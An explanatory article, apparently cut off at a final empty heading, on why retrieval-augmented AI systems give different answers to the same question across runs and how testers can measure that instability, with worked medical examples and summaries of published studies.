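# Measuring how much retrieval-augmented answers change when the same question is asked again

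## Asking a retrieval-augmented system the same question twice

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them. Search engines use it for the written summaries above their lists of links, and companies use it to answer questions from their own manuals. A RAG system can give different answers when the same person types the same question again a few minutes later. A run is one complete pass of the system, from query to answer. Answer instability is change in the content of the answer between runs of an identical query, and anyone who can repeat the query can measure it.

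The language model alone accounts for part of this instability. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three leading models of early 2025 on 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one of the three judges had dissented. A model first condensed each case to five paragraphs with the facts and the best arguments for either side, so the tested models did not look anything up. Each tested model received the identical text twenty times and was asked which party should win, with the temperature at zero, which should remove randomness from the output. Claude 3.5 still gave different winners across the repeated runs on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

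These figures count a question as unstable if even one of its twenty runs gave a different answer, and for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 a disproportionate number of the unstable questions fell just short of full agreement. When a question splits 19 to 1, two randomly chosen runs disagree only 10% of the time. The questions were also chosen to be hard, but difficulty explains less of the instability than one might expect, because only 24 questions were unstable for all three models, compared with about 11.5 expected by chance. A developer who tests one model would therefore learn little about which questions will be unstable for another.

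All three models are now old, but the problem persists in newer ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks for AI agents (language models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps). Consistency of success or failure across the five attempts remained low for all 15 models.

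Retrieval alone also does not guarantee the same answer each time. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) asked 209 yes-or-no questions of five search products that write their answers with a language model, and repeated each question after five minutes and after 24 hours. Another language model served as the grader, labelling each answer affirmative, negative or mixed. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI Overviews first answered "no", which is correct, and five minutes later "yes". The table shows how often the label changed from the first run.

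| Search product | Temperature zero, 5 minutes | Temperature zero, 24 hours | Default temperature, 5 minutes | Default temperature, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with optional search | 9% | 10% | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-4o Search | 16% | 17% | 15% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search | 15% | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Google AI Overviews | 17% | 16% | 11% | 17% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 27% | 28% | 27% | 24% |

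GPT-4o Search and AI Overviews accept no temperature setting, so for these two products the right half of the table repeats the test in the left half. The five-minute rate for AI Overviews still moved from 17% to 11%, which gives an idea of how much such percentages can vary on a sample of this size. The researchers chose ambiguous questions, keeping only those to which a language model gave a 40 to 60% chance of "yes", so everyday queries may well flip less often. The table counts both full reversals and moves from "yes" to "mixed" as flips.

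### The steps behind one answer

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's RAG system how long a patient must go without food before an operation. A typical system answers in six steps.

1. Query rewriting. A language model turns the question into one or more search queries, such as "preoperative fasting adults". Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the tests by Kirsten and colleagues, turned a question about the main goals of a US health commission into two searches, one for its "goals" and one for its "objectives".
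2. Embedding. Another model converts the query into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The system has already done the same for every passage in its document collection.
3. Index search. The software searches the index, the store of passage vectors, for those nearest to the query's vector and returns a few dozen candidates.
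4. Reranking. A slower and more careful model scores each candidate against the query and puts the candidates in a new order.
5. Packing. The software pastes the best passages into the prompt, together with the question and some instructions. In the experiments that Ning and Li (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, describe, the prompt held the top eight documents, each with an identifier, a web address and up to 1,200 characters of text. A passage in ninth place might as well not exist.
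6. Generation. The language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes the scores again. If the first token is "No" instead of "Yes", everything after it follows from a different beginning.

Before turning the scores into probabilities, the software divides them by a number called the temperature. A high temperature spreads the choice over many tokens, while zero, by convention, means always taking the token with the top score. A random seed is the starting number for the generator that makes the random picks, and the same seed produces the same series of picks. Neither setting guarantees a repeatable answer on a hosted service, partly because of rounding in parallel arithmetic. Users often cannot change these settings. For example, Rabanser and colleagues note that reasoning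 models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature.

Some newer systems, called agentic RAG, also let the language model determine how many searches to make and when to stop. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) gives an example from a deployed system for product documentation. A question about usage reporting led to four parallel searches on one run and three, with different emphases, on another.

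Testers can split the process between steps 4 and 5 by saving a retrieval snapshot, which is the exact set of passages that one retrieval returned, in order. They can then repeat the generation many times from the same snapshot, and any remaining change in the answers must come from the later steps.

### Wording, content and decision

The answers "Six hours for food, two for clear fluids" and "No solid food for six hours beforehand; water is fine until two hours before" to the nurse's question differ only in wording. An answer that leaves out the fluids differs in content. So does "nothing by mouth from midnight", which may also change the nurse's decision.

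Ning and Li measured how much results at the first two levels can differ. A language model answered each of 400 factual questions twice from the same fixed passages. The two texts differed in about 75% of cases, even after software removed trivial differences in form. When a language model judged whether the two answers gave the same fact, it found disagreement in only about 11% of cases. Comparing the text alone would have overstated the instability almost sevenfold.

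Whether a difference in content changes a decision depends on the reader. If the operation is at eight in the morning, a six-hour fast begins at two, when the patient is asleep, so the midnight rule hardly matters. If the operation is at three in the afternoon, the patient may have breakfast under the six-hour rule but not under the midnight rule. A grader who sees only the text cannot know which patient it concerns, so a test that compares decisions has to specify a reader and a situation in advance.

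Some changes between attempts are easy to miss because one of the answers looks harmless. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) asked three kinds of retrieval system the same 20 questions, three times each, at temperature zero. The grade changed between attempts in 9 of the 60 combinations of question and system. Seven of the nine came from a system that translates questions into database queries. On some questions, that system declined to answer on one attempt and gave a false answer on another, so a test with a single attempt might have recorded only the refusal. None of the nine came from plain vector RAG, which simply fetches the nearest passages. This is modest evidence in its favour, because seeing no changes on 20 questions is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

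A change in the answer between runs is a defect if the question and the facts needed to answer it stayed the same and the difference would alter what the reader does. The relevant facts are those in the world, or in the documents the system has to follow, whether or not the system retrieved them. For example, a new answer is correct if the hospital adopts a new fasting guideline between two runs, but the system is at fault if the guideline stayed the same and the second search missed it.

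Evidence from outside the laboratory often does not specify these conditions. According to Search Engine Journal, the Guardian reported that repeating the same health search could produce different AI summaries at different times, drawn from different sources. Google disputed the newspaper's examples and conclusions. The report gives a reason to run a controlled test but cannot replace one, because web pages may have changed between searches and two different summaries may still send a patient to the same doctor.

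The legal questions are a harder case for the definition. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers for Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found no unsound analysis in any of them; the answers gave the arguments different weight. Even if both conclusions are defensible, the flip matters to a client deciding whether to settle, because the two answers point to different actions and a reader who sees only one has no warning that the other was nearly as likely. The study forced a choice between two parties. A product that was free to report a close case could have given that answer every time, which would have been both stable and more informative.

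### Reliability and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, while reliability is the degree to which repeated runs give the same answer, right or wrong. Suppose the hospital's index still holds an outdated guideline and the search always ranks it first. Every nurse who asks about fasting is then told that patients may not eat or drink after midnight. The answers are perfectly reliable but always wrong, and repeating the question would not reveal the error.

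Stability and accuracy can diverge in real data as well. In the legal study, Claude 3.5 was unstable on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o, yet it agreed with the court no more often (52.9% against 53.9%, with a margin of about one point on each). *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison, although the task was sorting research records, not RAG. Two runs of GPT-5.4 under nominally identical conditions kept 261 and 262 of the 316 records that belonged in the review, but 29 of the 316 were kept in only one run. Both runs missed another 40, and rerunning the model cannot expose errors that repeat in this way.

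The distinction matters because it affects what an operator can do about the failures. Suppose two systems both answer 80% of questions correctly. The first always fails on the same fifth of the questions, so the operator can identify them and fix the problem, or send those questions to a person. The second has a 20% chance of failing on any question, so if it is asked the same question twice, one answer will be right and the other wrong 32% of the time. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, the two systems cannot be distinguished by accuracy alone.

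The documentation system that Gupta and colleagues studied lies between these extremes. They ran 739 questions ten times each and checked whether the system retrieved the correct page. It did so in 61.5% of all runs, in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, and in all ten runs for 50.9%. If every retrieval had been an independent draw with the same 61.5% chance of success, fewer than 1% of the questions would have succeeded in all ten runs. Retrieval therefore succeeded every time or failed every time for most questions, and varied between runs for the remaining 18.5%.

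### Rerunning and rephrasing

All the results so far come from repeating an identical query. Testers also rephrase the question, which exposes different sources of variation. When the query is identical, any change in the answer must arise inside the system or in its document collection. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how language models analyse customer feedback, therefore keeps the prompt, the documents, the provider's configuration and the path through the system fixed. Rephrasing the question affects both retrieval and generation in a RAG system. The new wording gets a different vector, so the system may fetch different passages, and the language model also receives a different question. A nurse who types "nil by mouth rules" instead of "fasting before surgery" may well get an older document.

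Rabanser and colleagues therefore score consistency and robustness to the prompt separately. They ran each task five times unchanged to measure consistency, and had a language model write five paraphrases of each task to measure robustness. Many models did worse solely because of the phrasing, and the size of the effect varied substantially between models. In its review of earlier work, the legal paper *Silicon Formalism* (2026) also lists sensitivity to slight changes of wording and inconsistent answers to the exact same question as distinct findings.

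A paraphrase test can easily mix variation caused by wording with variation between identical runs. If a tester sends five wordings once each and one answer differs from the rest, the wording may be responsible, or the system may give that answer on one run in five whatever the wording. The tester can separate these explanations only by running each wording several times.

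## Scoring how much repeated answers differ

A tester who runs a question ten times has ten texts and needs a number for how much they differ. The choice of measure matters, because the same ten texts can look almost identical on one measure and very unstable on another. Suppose a pharmacist asks a hospital's RAG system ten times which over-the-counter painkillers a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, should avoid. The hospital's guideline names ibuprofen, aspirin and naproxen. The answers in this invented example are:

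| Runs | Answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Avoid ibuprofen, aspirin and naproxen. | Yes |
| 4, 5 | Not safe with warfarin: ibuprofen, aspirin, naproxen. | Yes |
| 6, 7 | Avoid aspirin, ibuprofen and naproxen. | Yes |
| 8, 9 | Avoid ibuprofen and aspirin. | No |
| 10 | Safe with warfarin: ibuprofen, aspirin, naproxen. | No |

Runs 8 and 9 leave out naproxen, and run 10 leaves out the word "not". Ten answers form 45 pairs, and most common measures are averages over these pairs.

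| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text match | Pairs with identical text: 6 of 45 | 0.13 |
| Share of the commonest answer | Runs with the most frequent text: 3 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Pairwise disagreement rate, by meaning | Pairs that give different advice: 23 of 45 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise disagreement rate, by verdict | Pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer: 21 of 45 | 0.47 |
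| Jaccard index | Items in both lists divided by items in either list, averaged over pairs | 0.88 |
| Rank-biased overlap | Overlap of the two lists, weighted towards the top, averaged over pairs | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of correct runs, here 0.7 | 0.16 |

A high number means instability for the two disagreement rates and stability for the rest.

Exact text match treats "Avoid ibuprofen" and "Not safe with warfarin: ibuprofen" as different answers. The share of the most common answer has the same weakness, and it also doesn't reflect how much the other answers vary. If the tester groups answers by meaning, the share rises to 0.70, but it would still be 0.70 if the three remaining runs all gave different advice. The disagreement rate by meaning would rise in that case, but it requires a grader to decide which answers mean the same thing. It also counts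 every difference equally, so leaving out naproxen counts as much as permitting all three drugs.

### Lists and their order

The Jaccard index compares only which items appear. Run 10 lists the same three drugs as the correct answers, so it scores the maximum of 1 against them while giving the opposite advice. The index is also unaffected by order, which matters when readers tend to pick whatever comes first. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts asking for a list to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for Germany and for the United States. Two answers to the same prompt had an average Jaccard index of 0.60 and named a different first item 32% of the time. Among pairs of lists with identical items, which score 1, the order differed in 21.5% and the first item in 8.1%.

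Rank-biased overlap takes order into account. The software compares the first items of the two lists, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and averages the overlaps with weights that shrink at each step. With the setting that Busch-Geertsema and colleagues used, the weights start at 30%, 21% and 14.7%. The lists "ibuprofen, aspirin, naproxen" and "aspirin, ibuprofen, naproxen" overlap fully at every step except the first, so they lose 30% and score 0.7. This penalty is misplaced for lists of drugs to avoid, because their order makes no difference to the patient.

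Leaving out naproxen, however, does not lower the score. When one list ends early, the standard version of the measure extrapolates from the overlap so far, so "ibuprofen, aspirin" scores 1 against the full list. This problem affects a medical answer with two or three items much more than a long list. In the data of Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, where lists averaged between eight and nine items, about 83% of the weight fell on positions that both lists reached.

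### Outcome consistency

Rabanser and colleagues define outcome consistency from the variance of the verdicts. If a question gets a correct answer with probability p, and the grader scores each run 1 or 0, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. They divide the variance by 0.25 and subtract the result from 1, which gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), or (2p − 1)². An earlier preprint of their paper stated the calculation wrongly, but the published version has the correct formula.

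If a question is answered correctly with probability p, two runs give different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), since either the first is right and the second wrong or the reverse. Outcome consistency is therefore 1 minus twice the verdict disagreement rate, and a coin toss scores 0. This score contains the same information as the disagreement rate but looks harsher. A question that gets a correct answer nine times in ten scores only 0.64. A question that always gets a wrong answer scores 1 because its verdict never changes.

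The score overstates agreement when there are few runs, because the formula effectively also pairs each run with itself, and a run always agrees with itself. For the warfarin question, the formula gives a disagreement rate of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but the actual pairs give 0.47. With five runs, a question with two equally likely answers scores 0.20 on average instead of 0.

### Text measures overstate the defect

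Longer medical answers show the same gap between changed text and changed meaning that Ning and Li found in short factual ones. Buskila (2026), in *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering*, asked five models 100 consumer health questions ten times each, without retrieval and at a temperature of 0.2. Even ignoring capitalization and punctuation, the share of runs that gave the most common text was between 0.11 and 0.26, where 0.10 is the lowest possible value with ten runs. Yet the average similarity in meaning between runs, measured by BERTScore, was between 0.94 and 0.97.

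One of the models, Gemma 3 4B, described the rare bleeding disorder afibrinogenemia in ten different texts, with a similarity of 0.98. The descriptions were essentially the same, although one mentioned that the disorder often appears in infancy and another that it causes bleeding into joints and muscles. Buskila concludes that most of the variation is paraphrase.

Exact matching is even stricter when answers are long. If each sentence of a six-sentence answer had an independent 80% chance of coming out the same, the whole text would match only 26% of the time. Measures that give credit for partial matches reduce this problem but don't remove it. For the documentation system that Gupta and colleagues studied, answers from different runs averaged 0.49 on BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that two texts share, but 0.90 on BERTScore.

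### Similarity scores understate it

BERTScore starts from a language model that turns every token of both texts into a vector. For each token in one text, the software finds the most similar token in the other, and then it averages these similarities:

BERTScore = (1/m) × the sum, over the m tokens of the first text, of the highest cosine similarity to any token of the second

The usual version does this in both directions and combines the results. A changed number or a missing "not" affects only one or two terms of a long average, and the new number often has a vector similar to the old one's.

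BERTScore can miss large differences between numbers. In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that it gives 0.97 to a pair of sentences that report a 2% and a 20% increase in revenue. It also scored "Revenue increased by 4%" as closer to "40%" than to "3.56%". The score does partly reflect the size of a change. When Huang and colleagues altered the number in a sentence in several ways, BERTScore ranked the nearest number above the farthest in 83 to 92% of cases, depending on the type of change. But when they compared changes in different sentences, it ranked the smaller change as more similar in only 48 to 67% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. A tester who sets one cut-off for all questions relies on comparisons across different sentences. The sentences in the study came from finance, but BERTScore is calculated the same way for 5 mg and 50 mg.

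Measures that turn a whole sentence into a single vector also have trouble with negation. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" may receive a high similarity score. In an example from *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), one model rated a sentence about a polar bear study and obesity as more similar to its negation (0.94) than to its paraphrase (0.82). Runs 4 and 10 of the warfarin example also differ by a negation.

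BERTScores also fall within a narrower range than the scale suggests. When Buskila compared the models' answers with reference answers, the BERTScores were all about 0.84 or 0.85, while a grading model gave the same answers average correctness marks ranging from 0.45 to 0.76. A score of 0.95 between runs therefore does not mean that 95% of the content is the same, and Buskila warns about this high floor. Most of the variation may well be paraphrase, but the similarity scores alone are not enough to establish that.

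The documentation system's answers had an average BERTScore of 0.90, but a language model used as a grader classified 8,092 of the 33,255 answer pairs (24%) as not conveying the same answer. In one pair, the first answer was that production sandboxes "cannot be reset" and the second was that they can be, "with caution". Many of these pairs differed only in how complete the answers were, so 24% is not the contradiction rate. But a tester who looked only at the similarity score would have had little reason to search for contradictions.

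### Grouping answers by meaning

A better approach is to group answers that have the same meaning and then measure how they are spread across the groups. A common test puts two answers in the same group only if each implies the other. "Avoid ibuprofen, aspirin and naproxen" implies "Avoid ibuprofen and aspirin", but the second does not imply the first, so answers that omit naproxen go in a separate group. The ten warfarin answers fall into groups of seven, two and one.

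Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect hallucinations, summarizes this spread in one number. If q is the share of runs in a group, the entropy is the sum of −q × ln(q) over all groups. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 0.80, which corresponds to about 2.2 equally common answers. It would be 0 if all ten runs had the same meaning and 2.30 if all ten had different meanings. Grouping the same runs by exact text would have given 1.56, or almost five equally common answers.

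The pairwise disagreement rate by meaning uses the same groups and is easier to explain, because it is the chance that two people who ask the same question get different advice. A tester can also calculate it when the answers don't fall into consistent groups. Ning and Li had a language model judge every pair of answers separately, and occasionally it judged A the same as B and B the same as C, but A different from C. No grouping fits these judgments, but the tester can still count the pairs judged different. Neither measure shows which meaning is correct or how much harm a rare answer could do.

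### Why a steady average hides flipping answers

Many evaluations report only the share of correct answers and how much it varied between runs. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, ran several systems ten times each on 469 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The simplest RAG system, which searched once and then answered, agreed with the expert consensus 71.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points across runs. Many individual answers could still have changed between runs, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.

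The standard deviation does make it possible to estimate how many verdicts change. Each question has its own probability p of a correct answer, and its 0/1 score has a variance of p(1 − p). A run's average is the sum of N such scores divided by N. If the scores vary independently of each other, their variances add up, and dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N². This gives:

variance of a run's average = average of p(1 − p) ÷ N

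Since two runs give different verdicts on a question with probability 2p(1 − p), it follows that:

share of questions that change verdict = 2 × N × variance of a run's average

For the myeloma study, this is 2 × 469 × 0.009² = 0.076, so about 36 of the 469 questions (7 to 8%) change verdict between two runs. If each change is as likely to be a gain as a loss, 36 changes typically leave a net difference of only about six questions, or 1.3 percentage points.

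The 7.6% estimate is rough. Because the standard deviation is rounded to 0.9, the estimate could be anywhere from 6.8 to 8.5%. The standard deviation also comes from only ten runs, so a 95% interval would run from about 4 to 25%. Nor does the estimate identify which questions are responsible. The same 7.6% could come from about 70 questions with 50/50 outcomes while all the others stay fixed, or from a larger number that flip less often.

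A far less stable system could have an average score that is almost as steady. If every question had the same 71.5% chance of a correct answer, two runs would disagree on 41% of the verdicts, yet the average would have a standard deviation of only 2.1 points. With 10,000 questions, the standard deviation would fall below half a point, but the individual answers would be no more stable.

### Does the myeloma study fit the assumptions?

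The derivation assumes that each score is 0 or 1, which is true for 399 of the 469 questions. The other 70 asked for lists, such as the periods in which a patient received a drug. Moll and colleagues scored those answers with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of listed entries that are right with the share of right entries that the system listed. For these questions, the formula gives the average squared change in the score, which is never more than the share of run pairs in which the score changes, so partial scores push the estimate down.

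The 200 simplest and the 90 most complex questions were scored only 0 or 1, so the formula fits them better. Their standard deviations of 1.7 and 2.7 points imply that 12% and 13% of verdicts change between runs. For the middle group, which contained all the list questions, the formula gives only 3%.

Independence is harder to check. Each question gets its own call to the language model, so a random choice in one answer should not affect another. But if something shifts all the answers in a run together, such as a change on the server, the average varies more between runs and the formula overstates the number of flips. The simple system shows no sign of this. If its three groups of questions varied independently, the overall standard deviation would be 0.96 points, close to the reported 0.9.

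The formula gives an impossible result for a more elaborate system in the same study, which could search repeatedly. This system averaged 75.4% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, which would imply that 45% of the verdicts change, but the maximum for a system with this average is 37%. Either its scores on different questions tended to rise and fall together from run to run, or the ten runs happened to vary unusually widely. Moll and colleagues had a score for every question on every run but averaged these over the ten runs before their analysis. Counting the changes directly from the original scores would avoid both problems.

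### Two wrong answers can still differ

Even a direct count of verdicts misses some changes. Runs 8 and 10 of the warfarin example are both wrong, so they count as agreeing under a correctness score, although one omits a drug and the other permits all three. Two of the 45 pairs share a verdict but differ in meaning like this, so the disagreement rate is slightly higher by meaning than by verdict.

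Accuracy scores can miss many changes in a system's answers. Ning and Li enlarged the document collection of a RAG system and compared 800 pairs of answers from before and after. In 80 pairs, only one of the two answers matched the reference. In another 155, the answer changed but neither version matched. For example, the system first dated the birth of a character's baby to April 4, 2002 and later to May 16, and both answers were scored as wrong. Some of the 155 pairs may have included correct answers that were too long to match the reference exactly.

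Some of this change would have occurred even if the documents had stayed the same. Ning and Li therefore subtract the disagreement between repeated runs on the same collection (10.9%) from the disagreement between the two collections (21.1%), and attribute the remaining 10 or so percentage points to the new documents. They could make this comparison only because they had saved the answers, since a tester who saves only verdicts cannot measure such changes later.

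## Variation that comes from retrieval

If two searches return different passages, the language model writes from different material, and the answer may change even if the model always gives the same output for the same input. How often this happens depends heavily on the system. A search of a fixed collection on one computer can return the same passages every time, while an engine that searches the live web may cite mostly different pages a few minutes later.

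### The rewritten query

In many systems, a language model writes the search query, so the query can change before it reaches the index. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, sent 651 questions about home internet in the US to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, 13 times over 11 days. ChatGPT's model, GPT-5.4 nano, turned each question into about four short queries that kept 43% of the question's words. In 23% of its queries it added the current year, and in 28% it added a brand that the user had not named.

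When ChatGPT's model was asked the same question twice on one day, its two sets of search queries had a Jaccard index of only 0.027. The index presumably compares whole queries, so "best fiber internet 2026" and "best fiber provider 2026" would count as entirely different. It therefore probably understates how similar the searches were in meaning, but the cited pages also overlapped by only 15%.

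Some products repeat their queries far more often than others. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues recorded the queries that ChatGPT and Perplexity reported for 400 combinations of prompt and country, with 50 runs each. Perplexity used the same single query in every run for 298 of the combinations, while ChatGPT did so for two.

### Repeating a search on a fixed index

Comparing a query with every vector in a large collection is slow, so most systems use approximate search, which examines only a promising part of the index. One popular method, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows these links towards the query. Building the links involves random choices, and parallel processors may add numbers in a different order each time, so developers often suspect approximate search when results change between runs.

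Wang, Tallent and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, tested this suspicion with a tool called ReproRAG. Their standard set-up had 100,000 documents and 1,000 queries from MS MARCO, a public dataset for testing search, and ran every query five times. To test the index, they computed the document vectors once and rebuilt the index from them before each run. Exact search and three approximate methods each returned the same documents in the same order on every run. So did searches on a graphics processor and searches with the collection divided among four computers.

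Approximate search can therefore be perfectly repeatable, but Wang and colleagues had fixed the random seeds and the number of parallel threads, so each rebuild used the same random choices. *Non-deterministic results from KnnVectorQuery?*, a bug report for the widely used search library Apache Lucene, however, describes results that differed slightly every night, even though the developers had built the index the same way each time. They fixed the problem in version 9.1.

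Large services also keep several copies of an index, called replicas, and may send the same query to a different copy each time. In *There is a phenomenon in which the results change*, a post on the forum of the search company Elastic, bbasosuho asked about changing search results, and the reply attributed the changes to the replicas, since each one builds its own HNSW network. RavenDB's documentation page *What Affects Vector Search Results* adds that the order in which documents enter the index can affect the network, so two databases with the same documents may return different results. To check for differences between replicas, a developer has to repeat the searches on the production service, because a test copy on a single machine would not show them.

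### Adding documents

Operators often add new documents to an existing index without rebuilding it. Wang and colleagues put about 7,920 documents in an index, ran 100 queries, added about 1,980 documents and ran the queries again. On average, 79 to 81% of the documents in the original top 50 were still in the top 50, depending on the type of index. The documents that remained kept their order.

The new documents made up 20% of the enlarged collection, so if they were as relevant as the old ones, they would take about 10 of the 50 places even in an exact search. A fifth of the original results could therefore drop out without any instability in the search. An exact search would also keep the remaining old documents in the same order, because adding a document does not change the distance between the query and an old one.

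The differences between queries also fit this explanation. If each of the 50 places has a 20% chance of going to a new document, the share of original documents that remains should range from roughly 66 to 94% across 100 queries. The actual range for HNSW was 64 to 92%. Wang and colleagues did not report results from an exact search for comparison, but their figures show no sign that approximation made the loss worse.

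Losing a passage can affect the answer even when the loss is not caused by the index. Under the same assumption, a system that puts the top eight passages in its prompt would keep all eight for only about one query in six (0.8⁸ = 0.17). The loss is a defect if, for example, one of hundreds of new staff newsletters pushes a hospital's fasting guideline out of the prompt.

### Changing the vectors

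The vectors can change if the operator stores their numbers with fewer digits to save memory. Wang and colleagues found that each format gave identical vectors in five runs, and that switching formats changed them only slightly. Compared with the standard 32-bit format, the vectors moved by about 0.0006 in the 16-bit format FP16 and 0.006 in BF16, another 16-bit format. Two vectors of length 1 can be up to 2 apart. Shifts this small should matter only when two passages are almost tied for the last place in the prompt, although Wang and colleagues did not report how the format affected the retrieved documents.

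Replacing the embedding model has a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues searched 5,000 documents with three models, using exact search so that only the model differed. Any two models shared only 43 to 54% of their top 50 documents, compared with 1% for random lists. The two lowest figures involve Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a general language model rather than the version its developers trained for search, so they may overstate the disagreement. But BGE and E5, which were both made for search, still shared only 54%. This disagreement causes variation between runs only if the operator replaces the model, but then the results of almost every query may change at once.

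### Stable answers from a closed collection

If neither the query nor the collection changes, a RAG system can be very consistent. In *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Buskila (2026) gave two small models 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, three times with retrieved passages and three times without. The search query was the question and its four answer options, with no rewriting by a language model. With retrieval, agreement between the three runs was 0.999 for Gemma 3 4B and 0.992 for MedGemma 4B, a version trained on medical material. Without retrieval, it was 0.997 and 0.992.

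The multiple-choice format accounts for part of this consistency, since a single letter doesn't show whether the explanation changed. In Buskila's test with open-ended medical questions, Gemma 3 4B rarely wrote the same text twice. The consistent multiple-choice answers were also often wrong. With retrieval, Gemma answered 47% of the exam questions correctly and MedGemma 51%.

A model that hardly ever changes its answer on identical input can still change many answers when the input is different. In the same experiment, Gemma answered 156 questions correctly only with the passages and 145 correctly only without them. Adding the passages changed whether its answer was correct on 24% of the questions, although accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. The two prompts also differed in wording, which may explain some of these changes, and adding passages is a bigger change than replacing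 one or two.

### The Reddit Answers audit

Deployed search products are harder to study because outsiders cannot hold the retrieval fixed. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) examined Reddit Answers, which searches Reddit posts and comments and summarizes them with quotations. They derived 10,000 queries from posts in 20 communities, submitted the whole set three times, about five hours apart, and compared the sources and texts of the answers for every pair of runs.

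| Result | Ten large communities | Ten small communities |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs with identical sources | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Queries with identical sources in all three runs | 27.2% | 11.6% |
| Nearly identical answers when the sources matched | 89.6% | 74.8% |
| Nearly identical answers when the sources differed | 0.01% | 0.01% |

For the large communities, the 0.01% is one pair out of 8,657. Goyal and colleagues conclude that essentially all variation between runs comes from retrieval.

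This conclusion is convincing for the text of the answers but less so for their content. Two answers counted as "nearly identical" if their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Because the answers quote their sources, different sources almost inevitably change the text, even if the advice is the same. Across all pairs from the large communities, the median similarity was 0.91, compared with 0.33 for answers to different questions from the same community. Many answers with different sources may therefore have given similar advice, but the audit did not measure how often the advice changed.

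When the sources for the large communities were not identical, they usually differed a lot, with a median Jaccard index of 0.26. Rounding errors or a few new posts would normally replace only the sources near the cut-off, so differences this large suggest another cause. A rewritten query or a switch to a different copy of the index could replace most of the list, but the audit could not observe either.

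### Could stored answers explain the pattern?

Many websites cache a finished response and send it again when the same request arrives. If Reddit did this, a repeated query would return the stored sources and text, and the match would not show that the language model is repeatable. A query that missed the cache would get new sources and new text. The results would look much like the table above. Goyal and colleagues write that the system "answers each submission afresh" but report no test of this.

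Some of their results are evidence against a simple cache of finished answers. A cached answer would be identical each time, but among pairs with matching sources, about 10% in the large communities and 25% in the small ones did not have nearly identical texts. A cache that deleted answers after a fixed time should also have produced about as many matches for small communities as for large ones, since the interval between runs was similar. Reddit might instead cache only the search results. The language model would then have written each answer anew, and the finding that it is consistent when given the same sources would still hold.

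Checking which runs match could provide a further test. With a single cache, the first and third runs should not match unless the second matches too. The shares in the table imply that about 44% of the queries from large communities had exactly one matching pair among their three runs. If that pair was often the first and third runs, a single cache could not explain the matches.

### Shared sources explain little in "Ask Again"

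In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found a much weaker connection between sources and answers in their 60,000 responses. If changes in retrieval were the main reason the first item differed in 32% of pairs, runs with similar sources should also have given similar lists.

Within each combination of prompt, product and country, runs that shared more visible source websites produced only slightly more similar lists. The correlation was between 0.06 and 0.11, so shared websites accounted for at most about 1% of the variation in similarity. Two ChatGPT runs with the same search query and the same cited websites had an average rank-biased overlap of 0.82, compared with 0.77 when only the query matched. Perplexity usually repeated its query, yet it changed its first item slightly more often than ChatGPT (34% against 28%). Fewer than 0.1% of the pairs had the same text, so stored answers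 cannot have had much effect.

The visible sources are a poor record of what the model read, so these results do not show that retrieval is unimportant. In tests by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT's model retrieved 26 pages per question on average and cited three. Two runs that cite the same three pages may differ in the other pages the model read. The model may also have read the same 26 pages in both runs but cited different ones because it wrote a different answer. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues compared websites, so two different pages from one site counted as a match.

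The order of the pages can matter too. Chen and Koudas gave the models eight sources in every rotation of their order. ChatGPT's model cited a given source in 60% of its answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model showed no such difference. For ChatGPT, a list of the retrieved pages that doesn't record their order would therefore leave out something that affects the answer.

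Busch-Geertsema and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of retrieval from those of generation. The company might also have sent some requests to a different model or included them in an experiment, and the commercial service that collected the answers might have added variation. More runs of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the total variation but would not identify its source.

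### Replaying saved passages

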